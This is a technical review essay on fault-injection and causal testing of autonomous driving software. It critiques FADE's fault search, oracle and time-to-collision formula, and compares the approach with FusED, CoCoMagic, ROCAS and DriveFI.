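The assumption that only the fault differs between the runs is the hardest to guarantee. Zhong and colleagues observed that when the computer running a simulation was short of processing capacity, sensor data could reach the driving software very late, which affected whether the car crashed. They concluded that rerunning a scenario with one part of the software replaced was not enough to establish the cause of a crash with certainty. The same objection applies to FADE, which replaces a healthy sensor with a faulty one.

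Injecting a fault can change the software's timing. A routine that paints raindrops on every camera frame, for example, takes extra computing time. If it delays each frame by 50 milliseconds, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers an extra metre before it reacts, and the tester may blame the raindrops for a collision that the delay caused. To control for the delay, the tester could also run the raindrop routine in the fault-free run, with the number of drops set to zero. Tian and colleagues describe no such control.

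Even with matched timing, simulated runs with identical settings can end differently, so a fault-free run may be safe only by chance. Suppose the car breaks a rule by chance in 20% of a scenario's runs, and FADE tries 40 instances of a harmless fault. The fault-free run has an 80% chance of being safe, and there is an 84% chance that more than five of the 40 faulty runs break a rule. FADE would therefore report the harmless fault as dangerous in about 67% of such scenarios. If the car breaks a rule by chance in only 5% of runs, that figure falls to about 1%.

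The threshold of five instances filters out rare accidents but not common ones, because FADE compares every instance with the same fault-free result. Repeating the fault-free run would help more. If the tester required that ten fault-free runs all be safe, the 67% would fall to about 9%.

### Near misses and unsafe baselines

A fault-free run can satisfy every rule and still come close to a crash. Suppose a car approaches a slower vehicle at a relative speed of 10 metres per second and uses up 10 metres of the gap while braking. Without the fault, it starts to brake with 10.5 metres left and the gap shrinks to half a metre, so the run counts as safe. If raindrops delay the braking by a tenth of a second, the car starts to brake with 9.5 metres left and hits the other vehicle at a relative speed of 2.2 metres per second.

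In a second scenario, the car without the fault brakes with 50 metres left. With a tilted LiDAR, it brakes with only 2 metres left and hits the other vehicle at 8.9 metres per second. The oracle records one violation in each scenario. The raindrops did cause the first collision, but almost any disturbance would have caused it, so we learn more from it about the scenario than about rain.

A stricter definition of safety would exclude the first scenario. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, count a run as unsafe if the car comes closer than a set distance to anything. With a limit of one metre, the healthy car would fail in the first scenario. But a healthy car that kept 1.1 metres away would still pass, so the limit would still admit scenarios that the healthy car only narrowly passes. Reporting how much the smallest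 distance shrank with the fault would be more informative. It shrank by at least half a metre in the first scenario and at least 40 metres in the second.

FADE has the opposite problem when the healthy car breaks a rule, because it skips the scenario and injects no faults. Suppose the healthy car passes a pedestrian safely but runs a red light at the next junction. Mist on the lens would have caused the car to hit the pedestrian, but FADE never runs that test because the unrelated red-light offence rules the scenario out. Slightly exceeding the speed limit would also rule it out.

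The scenarios that FADE skips are probably the difficult ones, where the car has the least room for error and a fault could do the most harm. Tian and colleagues don't report how many scenarios it skipped. The number may be small. In one of their experiments with 100 scenarios, they counted as many as 99 violations, so FADE could have skipped only a few if each scenario counted at most once.

Skipping also hides cases where a fault prevents a collision. A blurred camera, for example, might give the software less confidence in what it detects ahead, so the car slows down and avoids a collision it would have had without the fault. A study of how much a fault changes the overall risk would have to subtract such cases. Omitting them does little harm in FADE because it looks for violations that a fault can cause.

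### Two faults at once

Halpern's rule against superfluous causes matters when FADE injects a pair of faults, such as the overexposed camera and flooded LiDAR that a high beam can produce. FADE compares a run with both faults to a run with neither. If only the run with both faults crashes, at least one of the faults was responsible, but the comparison can't show which.

Two more runs of the same scenario, each with one of the two fault instances, would settle it:

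| LiDAR fault alone | Camera fault alone | Both faults | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Safe | Crash | The LiDAR fault is enough, and the camera fault is not needed |
| Safe | Crash | Crash | The camera fault is enough, and the LiDAR fault is not needed |
| Safe | Safe | Crash | The crash needs both faults |
| Crash | Crash | Crash | Either fault is enough |

FADE tests each fault by itself in separate searches, which can arrive at different parameter values. Comparing the totals gives a rough idea of whether the combination is worse, but doesn't show which row of the table a particular crash belongs in.

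### Golden runs and rival implementations

Engineers who inject faults into chips and ordinary programs have long used a reference run, called the golden run. They run the program without a fault, store its output, and compare each faulty run's output with it. If the outputs match, the fault had no visible effect, and if they differ, as when a payroll program prints a different salary, the fault corrupted the result.

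This works for a payroll program because its correct output is a fixed set of numbers, but a driving system has no single correct output. With a little dust on the lens, the car might brake a tenth of a second later and stop 20 centimetres further on. Its recorded positions would then differ from those in the golden run even though nothing went wrong. FADE still uses a reference run, but it compares the two runs by whether they broke a rule.

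Differential testing originally meant giving the same input to several programs that are supposed to do the same job, such as two compilers, and investigating wherever their outputs differ. None of the programs serves as the standard, so a difference shows that something may be wrong but not in which program. This produces many false alarms for driving software, since Apollo might overtake a parked van while Autoware waits behind it, and both could be right. FADE compares a program with the fault to the same program without it, and the fault-free version is the standard by definition.

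### Metamorphic testing and CoCoMagic

Metamorphic testing is for programs whose correct output nobody knows. The tester uses a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a certain way. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a program that calculates sines. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that the program gives the same answer for 1.3 and 1.3 + 2π. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong.

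Relations for driving are looser. Yousefizadeh and colleagues use 11, all from earlier research. Five require the car to slow down when the scene changes, for example when a pedestrian appears ahead or sunshine turns to rain. The other six require the car to steer around an obstacle in the same way even if the tester changes something such as the obstacle's size or the car's speed.

Metamorphic relations like these can expose a weakness before it leads to an accident. FADE's rules don't flag a car that fails to slow down for a pedestrian at the roadside unless the pedestrian steps out. However, the relations give less certain results. One of the 11 requires the car to slow down at night, but a car that was already going slowly may have no reason to, and LiDAR emits its own light, so it doesn't need daylight. FADE's obstruction and destination rules resemble metamorphic relations because they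 also compare two runs. Its rules on collisions and traffic violations are easier to defend because they apply to any single run.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues built a tool, CoCoMagic, that combines metamorphic and differential testing to find out what a software update has changed. It needs four runs: the old and the new version each drive the original scenario and a changed one. For each version, CoCoMagic calculates a score *E* for how badly the car broke the relation, with zero or less meaning that it complied. The result is

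difference = |max(*E*_new, 0) − max(*E*_old, 0)|

Suppose the test adds a pedestrian to the scenario. If the old version slows down as it should and the new one breaks the relation with a score of 1.5, the difference is 1.5. If both break it with a score of 1.5, the difference is zero, because the update didn't create the problem. Since the formula discards the sign, an improvement counts as much as a deterioration, and you need the separate scores to tell them apart.

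The researchers tried CoCoMagic on InterFuser, an end-to-end driving system, and on a version they had retrained with additional data. To limit the effect of chance, CoCoMagic repeated a test twice if its first score exceeded 0.2 and used the median of the three scores. This removes many flukes that look like violations, but it can miss a real violation that doesn't show up in the first run, because that test isn't repeated.

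Over ten repetitions of about 500 simulations each, the tests that CoCoMagic found had an average difference of 1.55, 53% higher than for a standard genetic algorithm. A further step summarises the results as rules that engineers can read. One rule describes scenes where vehicles on the left travel at fairly even speeds and static obstacles stand ahead or to the right. The retrained version did moderately better in these scenes, which accounted for 5.74% of the differences found.

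CoCoMagic changes the traffic and the weather but not the sensors. The same four runs would also work with a sensor fault as the change. They would then show whether an update had made the car more or less tolerant of a tilted LiDAR, which FADE's two runs can't show. The scores would also help with near misses, because they measure how much the behaviour changed.

### FusED: removing the suspected cause

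FADE adds a fault to a safe run, whereas FusED, by Zhong and colleagues, starts from a crash and removes the suspected cause. In their study, this was the fusion method in Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that combines camera and radar data and needs a human driver to supervise it.

At normal speeds, Openpilot's standard fusion method ignores a vehicle ahead unless the camera software is more than 50% confident that it is there. In one simulation, a green car collided with another vehicle and blocked the road. The radar measured the green car's position accurately, but the fusion method discarded the measurement because the camera software was only 49.9% confident that the car was there, and Openpilot drove into it.

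To test whether the fusion method caused a crash, FusED reruns the crash and replaces the method for the last 2.5 seconds. The substitute always outputs the sensor reading closest to the true value, which the simulator provides. If the crash no longer happens, FusED counts it as a fusion error. Otherwise, it discards the case.

Zhong and colleagues took more care than Tian and colleagues to hold everything else fixed. They drew a graph of all the variables they thought could influence a collision, and identified communication delay as the main one they couldn't control directly. To remove the delay, they advanced the simulator in fixed steps of 0.01 seconds, ran Openpilot on the simulator's clock, and made its modules wait for each other's messages. They also fixed the random seed for the other vehicles. They then reran 100 crashes and 100 safe runs, and all 200 ended as before, so the true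 rate of changed outcomes is probably below about 1.5%.

Because of these controls, FusED can miss crashes, and its version of Openpilot differs from the one on the road. Messages do arrive late on a real car, but a crash that depends on a late message can't occur in this set-up. Zhong and colleagues argue that the crashes they found would remain a concern, because Openpilot should drive better with fresh data, and this seems right.

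They also acknowledge that the fusion method may be at fault for a crash the substitute doesn't prevent, since some other method might have prevented it. They think a crash can't be wrongly attributed to the fusion method, because that method must have caused any crash the substitute prevents. This is true in the causal sense. However, the substitute uses the simulator's ground truth, and no real fusion method could always tell which sensor was right, so some of the crashes may have been unavoidable for any method that had only the sensor readings.

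In the same paper, Zhong and colleagues wrote an improved fusion method that uses no hidden knowledge and tried it on 182 distinct fusion errors. It prevented 137 of them (75%), so a better method was clearly possible in those cases. The experiment doesn't show whether a better method could have prevented the other 45.

The number of errors found also depends on how early the replacement starts. FusED found 48.6 distinct errors on average when it replaced the method 1.5 seconds before the crash, and 58.3 when it did so 3.5 seconds before. An earlier replacement gives the car more time to recover, so it avoids more crashes.

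FusED's test, which replaces the fusion method, would be a useful addition to FADE. When a tilted LiDAR leads to a crash, FADE shows that the crash wouldn't have happened without the tilt, but not whether the camera's output was still correct. If replacing the fusion method prevented the crash, the developers could improve the software. If it didn't, the data from both sensors might have been too poor, and the remedy would more likely be a sturdier mounting or another sensor.

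### What-if analysis of crashes

Other researchers have extended this approach from the fusion method to the whole driving system. Wan and colleagues give the example of the collision in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.2 seconds before the impact but classified her first as a stationary vehicle and later as an unknown stationary object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict where she was going. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Perception, prediction and planning could each have been at fault.

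In a delta test, the tool replaces one module's output with the ideal output and reruns the scenario. For perception, the simulator supplies the true positions of all objects. For prediction, it supplies the paths that other road users will actually take. If the crash disappears, the tool identifies that module as the cause. It then searches for the module's last message that, if correct, would have prevented the crash. Because two runs of a scenario never match message for message, the tool groups messages by the car's position, speed and acceleration.

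The tool handles planning differently because there is no perfect planner to substitute. It gives the planner ideal inputs and makes the car follow the planned trajectory exactly. If the crash still happens, the tool attributes it to the planner. This assumes that a good planner could have avoided the crash. The tool would presumably also attribute the crash to the planner when the pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead, even though no planner could have avoided it.

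The order of the tests can also affect the result, because the tool checks perception before prediction and stops at the first module whose replacement prevents the crash. In a case like the Uber collision, replacing either module might have prevented the crash, but the tool would report only perception. Still, it identified the right module for every real bug in Wan and colleagues' benchmark. When they included faults they had injected, it found the right message in more than 98% of cases.

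In *ROCAS*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) look for two causes of each accident, one outside the car and one in the software's settings. They credit earlier work on drones, including RVPlayer, which records disturbances such as gusts of wind and replays a flight with changes to see what would have happened. Road traffic is harder to replay because a car responds to other road users as well as to physical forces.

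In one example, a car stops without warning in a roundabout, where another vehicle could hit it from behind. ROCAS first changes the surroundings and finds that the car keeps driving if a red truck ahead is removed. It then restores the truck and changes the software's settings. Raising the speed limit makes no difference, but raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 prevents the stop. A neural network had mistaken the truck for something like a red light and put the probability that the car should brake at about 0.2, which was enough to trigger the brakes at the original threshold.

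ROCAS accepts a change of settings only if the car drives almost exactly as before until shortly before the accident. Otherwise it could prevent every collision by keeping the car parked. If FADE similarly required its two runs to match until shortly before the violation, it would exclude the fault that delays a car by three seconds and so puts it in the path of a lorry. But it would also exclude faults that cause harm gradually, such as a misaligned sensor that makes the car drift out of its lane.

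Apollo has 1,114 settings, too many to try without guidance. ROCAS compares the messages between modules in the accident and in the accident-free version, finds the module where they first diverge, and searches only that module's settings. This cut the search by 85.8% on average. Without this narrowing, ROCAS found no setting responsible for the accident within 12 hours.

Feng and colleagues call the settings they find "misconfigurations", which may be too strong a word. Removing the truck or raising the threshold prevents the stop, and a better neural network presumably would too. All three changes pass the causal test, so the test doesn't show which one to fix. In another accident, where the car reacted to the wrong traffic light, ROCAS raised the threshold to 0.9, but a car with that setting might also drive through a real red light. The altered settings did better than the originals in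 200 further tests, but those were slight variations of the original runs, so they may have included few situations in which the car needed to brake.

ROCAS found a setting responsible in ten of the 12 accident types that Feng and colleagues studied, which accounted for 137 of the 144 accidents. In one of the remaining types, another vehicle hit the stationary car from the side or from behind. In the other, the car had no possible route to its destination and drifted off the road. The software had no function for either situation, so there was no setting to change.

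## How the fuzzer searches the fault parameters

Testing every combination of ten values for each of the raindrop model's eight settings would take 100 million simulated drives per scenario, or about 95 years on one computer at half a minute per drive. FADE instead tries a small number of instances, keeps the ones that affect the driving most, and makes new instances from those.

This kind of search is a genetic algorithm, which loosely imitates evolution. It scores a population of candidates with a fitness function, then combines and alters the best ones to produce the next generation. Tian and colleagues based theirs on *MOSAT* (2022), which searches for dangerous traffic and has the same lead author.

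FADE searches for instances of one fault in one scenario at a time. It can't move a pedestrian closer to make a fault more dangerous, so its results depend heavily on the 100 scenarios it generates for each fault using data from real driving. In these scenarios, every other road user must start within range of the ego vehicle's sensors, share a stretch of road with that vehicle at some point, and keep to plausible speeds and accelerations. Each search starts with new random instances, even if the previous one found an arrangement of raindrops that would also be harmful in the new scenario.

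### Faults as genes

In genetic algorithm terms, each fault instance is an individual and each of its parameter values is a gene. The tilted LiDAR has two genes, one for each angle, so a tilt of 1 degree back and 0.2 degrees sideways is (1.0, 0.2). A raindrop instance has eight. All the genes of one fault form a chromosome. An individual normally has one chromosome, but has two when FADE injects a pair of faults, such as an overexposed camera and a flooded LiDAR.

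A search begins with four individuals whose genes are random. If half of all possible tilts cause a violation, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the first four does. The chance falls to 4% if only one in 100 raindrop instances causes a violation. If all four are harmless, the search has to move towards the dangerous instances by comparing harmless ones, so it needs a score that shows which run came closest to a violation.

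### Added risk

FADE scores each instance on two objectives, added risk and path deviation. Added risk uses the time to collision, the time until two road users would meet if they kept their present motion. In the simplest version, which assumes constant speeds, a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. *PAFOT* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Neelofar and Aleti, 2024) uses the smallest time to collision during a run as part of the score in its own search for dangerous traffic.

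FADE also takes the smallest value over the whole run and all other road users, and compares it with the fault-free run:

added risk = smallest time to collision without the fault − smallest time to collision with the fault

If the minimum time to collision is 3.5 seconds in the fault-free run and 1 second with the fault, the added risk is 2.5 seconds.

The subtraction has no effect on the search, which would rank the instances in the same order without it. All instances in a scenario share the same fault-free run, so FADE subtracts each instance's time to collision from the same 3.5 seconds, and the instance with the shortest time has the most added risk.

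Added risk also has a maximum. The time to collision is zero in any crash, so in this scenario every crash has an added risk of 3.5, whether the car hits a pedestrian at 2 metres per second or at 15. Only path deviation can rank one crash above another, so the score does not directly reward finding worse crashes. Tian and colleagues leave the severity of violations to future work.

### Path deviation

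For path deviation, FADE takes the ego vehicle's position at each recorded moment, measures how far it is from the position at the same moment in the fault-free run, and adds up the distances:

path deviation = Σ √[(*x*_fault − *x*_free)² + (*y*_fault − *y*_free)²]

A harmless fault can score much higher on path deviation than a dangerous one. Suppose FADE records ten positions a second. If a fault makes the car drift 1.5 metres towards oncoming traffic for two seconds, the path deviation is 20 × 1.5, or 30 metres. If another fault moves the car into an empty neighbouring lane, 3.5 metres to the side, for 20 seconds, the deviation is 200 × 3.5, or 700 metres, which is more than 20 times as much.

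Delays score even higher. A car that follows the same route at 15 metres per second, but one second late, is always 15 metres from its fault-free position. After 20 seconds, its path deviation is 3,000 metres, although it may only have hesitated at a junction.

Path deviation is still worth including because FADE's oracle counts obstruction and failure to arrive as violations, and time to collision is a poor guide to both. A car that mistakes a green light for a red one and never moves again may have a very long time to collision, but its path deviation grows every second. Path deviation also shows early in a search that a fault has changed the driving, which is useful if none of the first instances brought the car close to anything.

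FADE could reward harmless behaviour less. For example, it could measure the distance to the nearest point on the fault-free path, which would remove most of the effect of a delay, and score failure to arrive separately. A lane change would still increase this distance, and FADE would need information about the surrounding traffic to tell a safe lane change from a dangerous one.

### Pareto ranking

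FADE compares instances on both added risk and path deviation. It uses Pareto ranking, so there is no need to decide how many metres of deviation are worth one second of risk. *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) gives the standard definition. One candidate dominates another if it is better on at least one objective and no worse on any other. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto set, and their scores form the Pareto front.

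Suppose a generation includes these three instances:

| Instance | Added risk (seconds) | Path deviation (metres) | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 40 | None |
| B | 1.0 | 100 | None |
| C | 0.8 | 30 | A and B |

A has more added risk than B, but B has more path deviation, so neither dominates the other and both are on the front. C is worse than A and B on both objectives, so they survive ahead of it. Because FADE keeps four individuals, C could fill a spare place until there are four better ones.

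If FADE added the two numbers, B would rank higher, with 101 to A's 42.5, because path deviations happen to be larger numbers. If it measured deviation in kilometres, A would rank higher. Weights can correct for this, but someone has to choose them. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) uses a weighted sum because it aims to find as many unique violations as possible, rather than a good set of trade-offs. FADE selects for trade-offs but then reports a count of violations.

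Pareto ranking also keeps harmless detours. An instance that scores (0, 700) adds no risk, but no instance in the table dominates it because none deviates as much. It takes one of the four places and passes on its genes. It can't dominate A, so the main drawback is that FADE runs simulated drives on variations of the detour.

The Pareto front sometimes has more than four instances, and Tian and colleagues don't explain how FADE chooses among them. NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm with Pareto ranking, favours candidates whose scores are far from their neighbours'. If FADE does the same, it keeps a more varied set of outcomes, but two instances with very different scores can still have nearly identical genes.

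### Crossover and mutation

The surviving instances become parents. For each parent, FADE draws a random number between 0 and 1 and performs a crossover if the number exceeds 0.4. It then draws another and performs a mutation if that number exceeds 0.3. Crossover therefore happens about 60% of the time and mutation about 70%. If the draws are independent, 42% of parents undergo both, 28% only mutation, 18% only crossover and 12% neither.

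Tian and colleagues report trying values recommended in earlier work before settling on these. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50% for both operations in PAFOT because that led to violations fastest. The best values probably depend on the fault and the scenario.

For a single fault, FADE uses uniform crossover, which chooses separately for each gene whether to swap it between two parents. For example, if the tilts (1.0, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.8) swap only the sideways angle, the children are (1.0, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.2). If they swap both angles or neither, the children are copies of the parents. With an even chance of swapping each gene, half of all crossovers between tilts produce only copies. Less than 1% of crossovers between raindrop instances do, because they have eight genes, so crossover is much more useful for raindrops.

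Crossover only rearranges existing values. With four individuals, the search starts with four values for each parameter, and any new values have to come from mutation. FADE picks one gene at random and changes it by an amount drawn from a normal distribution, so small changes are more common than large ones. For example, the tilt (1.0, 0.8) might become (1.1, 0.8). Each gene of a raindrop instance has about a 9% chance of changing per generation, because the 70% chance of a mutation is divided among eight genes.

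The typical size of a mutation matters a lot, but Tian and colleagues don't give it. They describe the changes as adaptive without explaining how they adapt. Suppose the search starts at a tilt of 0.3 degrees and the car only fails above 1 degree. If a typical change is 0.05 degrees, the search needs many successful mutations in a row to reach a failure. A typical change of 1 degree could reach one in a single step, but would also tend to jump past a narrow dangerous range.

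For a pair of faults, parents exchange whole chromosomes. A child might get its overexposed camera from one parent and its flooded LiDAR from the other. This preserves combinations of settings that worked well within each sensor. However, the same lamp is supposed to cause both faults, and the exchange can combine the camera fault from a blinding lamp with the LiDAR fault from a dim one. Tian and colleagues don't describe anything that ties the two strengths together.

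### When the search stops

FADE runs the new instances, scores them, and keeps the best four from the current and previous generations combined. The search ends when the best four are the same in three consecutive generations.

The search can end quickly because it stops after two generations in a row without improvement. If each new generation has a 30% chance of improving on the best four, there is a 49% chance that the next two bring no improvement and the search ends, even though a third might have brought one. When PAFOT's scores stop improving, it instead restarts from random candidates, which may lead it to a different region of the search space.

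Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Empowered Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithm For Multi-Component Deep Learning Systems*, criticise existing searches for leaving a lot to chance by starting from random populations. They add that these searches tend to converge too early and then use many iterations to find a few similar violations. FADE, whose paper has the same lead author, has a random starting population of four, fixed thresholds and no restarts, so the criticism seems to apply to it too.

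The likely reason for these choices is computing time. With 24 faults, 100 scenarios per fault and ten repetitions, FADE needs about 24,000 searches. If each generation adds four instances, the shortest possible search takes 12 drives, or roughly 290,000 drives in total. At half a minute each, that is 100 days on one computer. A population of 40 would take ten times as long, even if every search ended after the same minimum number of generations.

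### The printed formula for time to collision

FADE's time to collision also takes acceleration into account. In principle this is an improvement, because a car that is already braking is in less danger than one that isn't. But the printed formula doesn't give the time to a collision. For each direction, it adds two terms:

*d*/Δ*v* + Δ*v*/Δ*a*

Here *d* is the gap, Δ*v* is the difference in speed and Δ*a* is the difference in acceleration. The first term is the ordinary time to collision at constant speed. The second is the time the speed difference would take to change by its current amount. Both are in seconds, but there is no reason to add them.

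If a gap of 20 metres is closing at 10 metres per second, with a closing acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it shrinks by 10*t* + ½ × 5*t*² metres in *t* seconds. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues use the same expression, with general symbols, in calculating a safe distance. The vehicles collide when the gap has shrunk by 20 metres, which takes about 1.46 seconds. The printed formula gives 20/10 + 10/5, or 4 seconds. Acceleration should shorten the time from the 2 seconds it would take at constant speed, but the formula doubles it.

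Other accelerations cause worse problems:

| Closing acceleration | What happens at constant acceleration | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² (the ego vehicle speeds up) | Collision after 1.5 s | 4 s |
| 0.1 m/s² (it hardly reacts) | Collision after 2.0 s | 102 s |
| −5 m/s² (it brakes) | No collision, 10 m to spare | 4 s |

The middle row is the most worrying. If a fault hid an obstacle, a tester would expect the car to drive steadily towards it, yet the formula makes this case look by far the safest of the three. The formula would also divide by zero if the acceleration difference were exactly zero.

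The table uses absolute values because, with the signs as printed, the first term would be negative whenever the ego vehicle caught up with a car ahead, which can't be the intention.

The formula also appears to take the smaller of a sideways time and a lengthwise time, although two vehicles collide only if both gaps are closed at once. An oncoming lorry that passes safely in the next lane closes only the lengthwise gap. If FADE's code treats this as a near collision, oncoming traffic could produce a very short time in every run and hide the effect of the fault.

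The formula is the same in the preprint and the published version of Tian and colleagues' paper, so the problem didn't arise in the final typesetting. The code may still calculate the time correctly, but only someone who reads it can tell which formula the experiments used.

Even if the experiments used the printed formula, the violations that FADE reported would still be valid, because the oracle doesn't use the time to collision. Pareto ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so an error that doubled every time to collision would not have changed the ranking.

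An error that changes the order is more serious, because FADE could discard a promising near miss and keep a harmless run, and so find fewer violations. But a car that fails to brake for an obstacle soon departs from its fault-free positions, so FADE may still keep the instance because of its path deviation. Actual crashes probably still score well too, because a crash changes the car's speed so abruptly that the second term becomes very small. The guidance would be poorest before the search finds its first crash, which is when it matters most.

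### Is guided search better than random sampling?

To test whether the genetic algorithm helps, Tian and colleagues replaced it with random sampling. For each fault and scenario, the random version tried as many instances as the guided search had. They repeated the comparison ten times, using the same scenarios for both versions.

In every repetition with camera faults, the guided search found more violations than random sampling and more types of fault that could cause them. For LiDAR faults, both methods identified all the dangerous types, but random sampling found fewer violations for each. Tian and colleagues call the difference for LiDAR significant, but they show the results only as a bar chart, without averages in the text or a statistical test. They conclude that the guided search is more effective, more efficient and "more comprehensive".

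The design is fair in important respects, since neither version had easier traffic or more attempts, and ten repetitions make it unlikely that one lucky search decided the result. The problem is that FADE counts a fault in a scenario only if it has more than five violating instances, so it treats five failures the same as none.

This rule favours a search that clusters. Suppose each version tries 30 instances. Random sampling spreads them over the whole parameter range, so its results depend on how much of that range is dangerous:

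| Share of the range that causes violations | Chance that random sampling finds at least one | Chance that it finds more than five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 96% | 7% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 57% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

When 10% of the range is dangerous, random sampling almost always finds a violation but seldom finds enough for the scenario to count as a success. A guided search that finds its first violation on the tenth attempt can use the remaining 20 to try similar instances. If half of those also fail, it has 11 violations and the scenario counts. Both versions have found the same weakness, but the totals include a success only for the guided search.

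Copies could widen the gap. A child is a copy of its parent when neither crossover nor mutation changes its genes. For tilts, where many crossovers change nothing, this would happen about 21% of the time. Tian and colleagues don't say whether FADE removes such copies. If it runs and counts them, one dangerous tilt could contribute several of the six violations it needs.

The published results fit this explanation. If LiDAR faults are dangerous over much of their range and camera faults over only a small part of theirs, random sampling would easily identify the LiDAR faults and miss some camera faults, as it did. But a search that is really better at finding rare failures would produce the same results, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the advantage comes from the counting rule.

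The rule filters out some chance violations, and a developer who wants to reproduce a failure would rather have a cluster of violations than an isolated one. But a tester could also filter out chance violations by rerunning each violation a few times, for both versions. The tester could then compare the versions by how many scenarios had at least one confirmed violation and how many drives each version needed to find it.

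Sorokin and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the guided search is more comprehensive. With two objectives, the best trade-offs usually form a curve, but the failures fill an area, so a search that converges on the curve will leave most of the area unexplored. They tested this on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits and on an automated parking system, for which they varied the car's speed, a pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian set off. They ran tests on a regular grid to map the failures, then measured how far each known failure was from the nearest one that a search had found.

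NSGA-II covered the failures no better than random search in either system. It did worse on the digit system under all three definitions of failure. On the parking system, it did worse under one definition and matched random search under the other two. Extra mechanisms to diversify the search narrowed the gap by 52.1% on average but didn't put NSGA-II ahead.

These results don't transfer directly to FADE. The theoretical argument assumes that the objectives determine what counts as a failure, while FADE's oracle applies separate rules. FADE also counts violations found before the search reaches the front, and those may be more spread out. Still, a search can easily find more failing instances than random sampling while covering fewer kinds of failure, and FADE's totals only measure the number of instances.

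Pareto ranking did better in *TESTNAV* (2026), a tool that searches for combinations of disturbances to a system's input. In one comparison, TESTNAV scored 0.704 for how efficiently it found the best trade-offs, against 0.510 for random search and 0.557 for a greedy search that always moved to the best neighbouring setting. This doesn't contradict Sorokin and colleagues, who measured coverage of failures rather than the trade-offs Pareto ranking is designed to find.

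*TESTNAV* also has a more useful pair of objectives, because it looks for disturbances that reduce performance a lot while changing the input as little as possible. Nothing in FADE favours mild faults. If FADE replaced its path deviation objective with mildness, the search would no longer reward harmless detours and would look for the smallest tilt that brings the car close to a crash.

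## Other ways to choose faults and scenarios

A genetic search must simulate a drive to score a fault. DriveFI, which Jha and colleagues published in 2019, instead predicts the effect of each fault with a statistical model and simulates only the faults that look dangerous. Most other fuzzers for driving software search for difficult traffic and don't inject faults into the car.

### DriveFI's safety margin

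DriveFI corrupts values inside the software rather than sensor data. One of its faults sets the throttle to its maximum, and another deletes an obstacle from the fused estimate of the surroundings, each for a single camera frame. Jha and colleagues defined 41 such faults. Each of their simulated drives with Apollo has 2,400 frames, so there are 98,400 ways to inject a single fault. At nine minutes per simulation, trying them all would take 615 days.

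To decide which are dangerous, DriveFI calculates a safety margin:

δ = *d*_safe − *d*_stop

Here *d*_safe is the distance to the nearest object in the car's path, and *d*_stop is the distance the car needs to stop with the hardest comfortable braking. DriveFI calculates the margin lengthwise and sideways, and treats the edges of the lane as objects. A fault is critical if it reduces the margin from above zero to zero or less.

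Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It follows a vehicle 41 metres ahead moving at the same speed. The car needs 40 metres to stop, so its margin is 1 metre. If a throttle fault raises its speed to 20.4 metres per second, it needs 41.6 metres and the margin falls to −0.6 metres. With a gap of 60 metres, the same fault would leave a margin of 18.4 metres, and DriveFI would not select it.

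### Predicting the next moment

The stopping distance depends on the car's speed, heading and steering angle just after the fault. DriveFI predicts these with a Bayesian network, a graph in which each node is a variable, such as the throttle command or the distance to an obstacle, and arrows run from causes to effects. Jha and colleagues based the arrows on the architecture of the driving software. Three connected copies of the graph represent three successive time steps, at 7.5 steps a second. Each variable follows a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the variables that point to it.

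DriveFI learns the weights from simulated drives. Some of these drives are healthy and others contain random faults, because many variables hardly change in healthy driving. It then makes its predictions as follows:

1. Drive the scenario without a fault and record every variable at every step.
2. At one step, set one variable to a faulty value and cut the arrows that lead into it.
3. Keep the recorded values of all variables that the fault can't affect, and calculate the most likely speed, heading and steering angle at the next step.
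4. Calculate the new stopping distance and check whether any margin remains.

Cutting the arrows makes the reasoning counterfactual. In recorded drives, full throttle usually goes with an empty road, because the software accelerates when it has room. In a model that relied on this correlation, full throttle might count as evidence that the road was clear. Once the arrows are cut, the road stays as it was in the recording and only the consequences of the throttle change.

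### The 561 faults

DriveFI selected 561 faults from three Apollo drives in under four hours. Simulating them took another 54 hours, and 460 of them (82%) led to hazards. Jha and colleagues counted a hazard if the car came within a metre of an obstacle in its path or strayed 80 centimetres from the centre of its lane. They describe 95% of the hazards as accidents with a pedestrian, though some may have been near misses because the one-metre threshold doesn't require a collision.

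The dangerous faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames. One drive, in which no other road user was in the car's lane, had no critical faults. In another, the critical moments came when the software first detected a pedestrian and when the car began to brake. The remaining drive also had critical moments in turns, where losing the lane markings for a single frame was critical if there was no vehicle ahead to follow.

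Jha and colleagues divide 615 days by four hours to calculate that DriveFI was 3,690 times as fast as simulating everything. However, the 615 days cover only one drive, whereas DriveFI searched three, and the four hours leave out the 54 hours of simulation. Correcting for both gives a factor of about 760. Training used 20 to 50 runs for each fault, which would add 5 to 13 days at nine minutes a run. If one round of training serves all three drives, DriveFI is still more than 100 times as fast.

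The comparison with random injection is harder to interpret. The 460 confirmed faults are about one in 640 of the 295,200 possible faults in the three drives, so 5,000 random picks from that list should have found about eight. Jha and colleagues found none with their 5,000 random injections, probably because many were milder. In 2,400 of them, they flipped bits in the graphics processor that ran NVIDIA's driving system, and fewer than 2% of these flips changed the commands to the car. Another 7.35% crashed or froze the software. Jha and colleagues set those aside because they expect a backup system to take over, but the car could have an accident if the backup responds too slowly.

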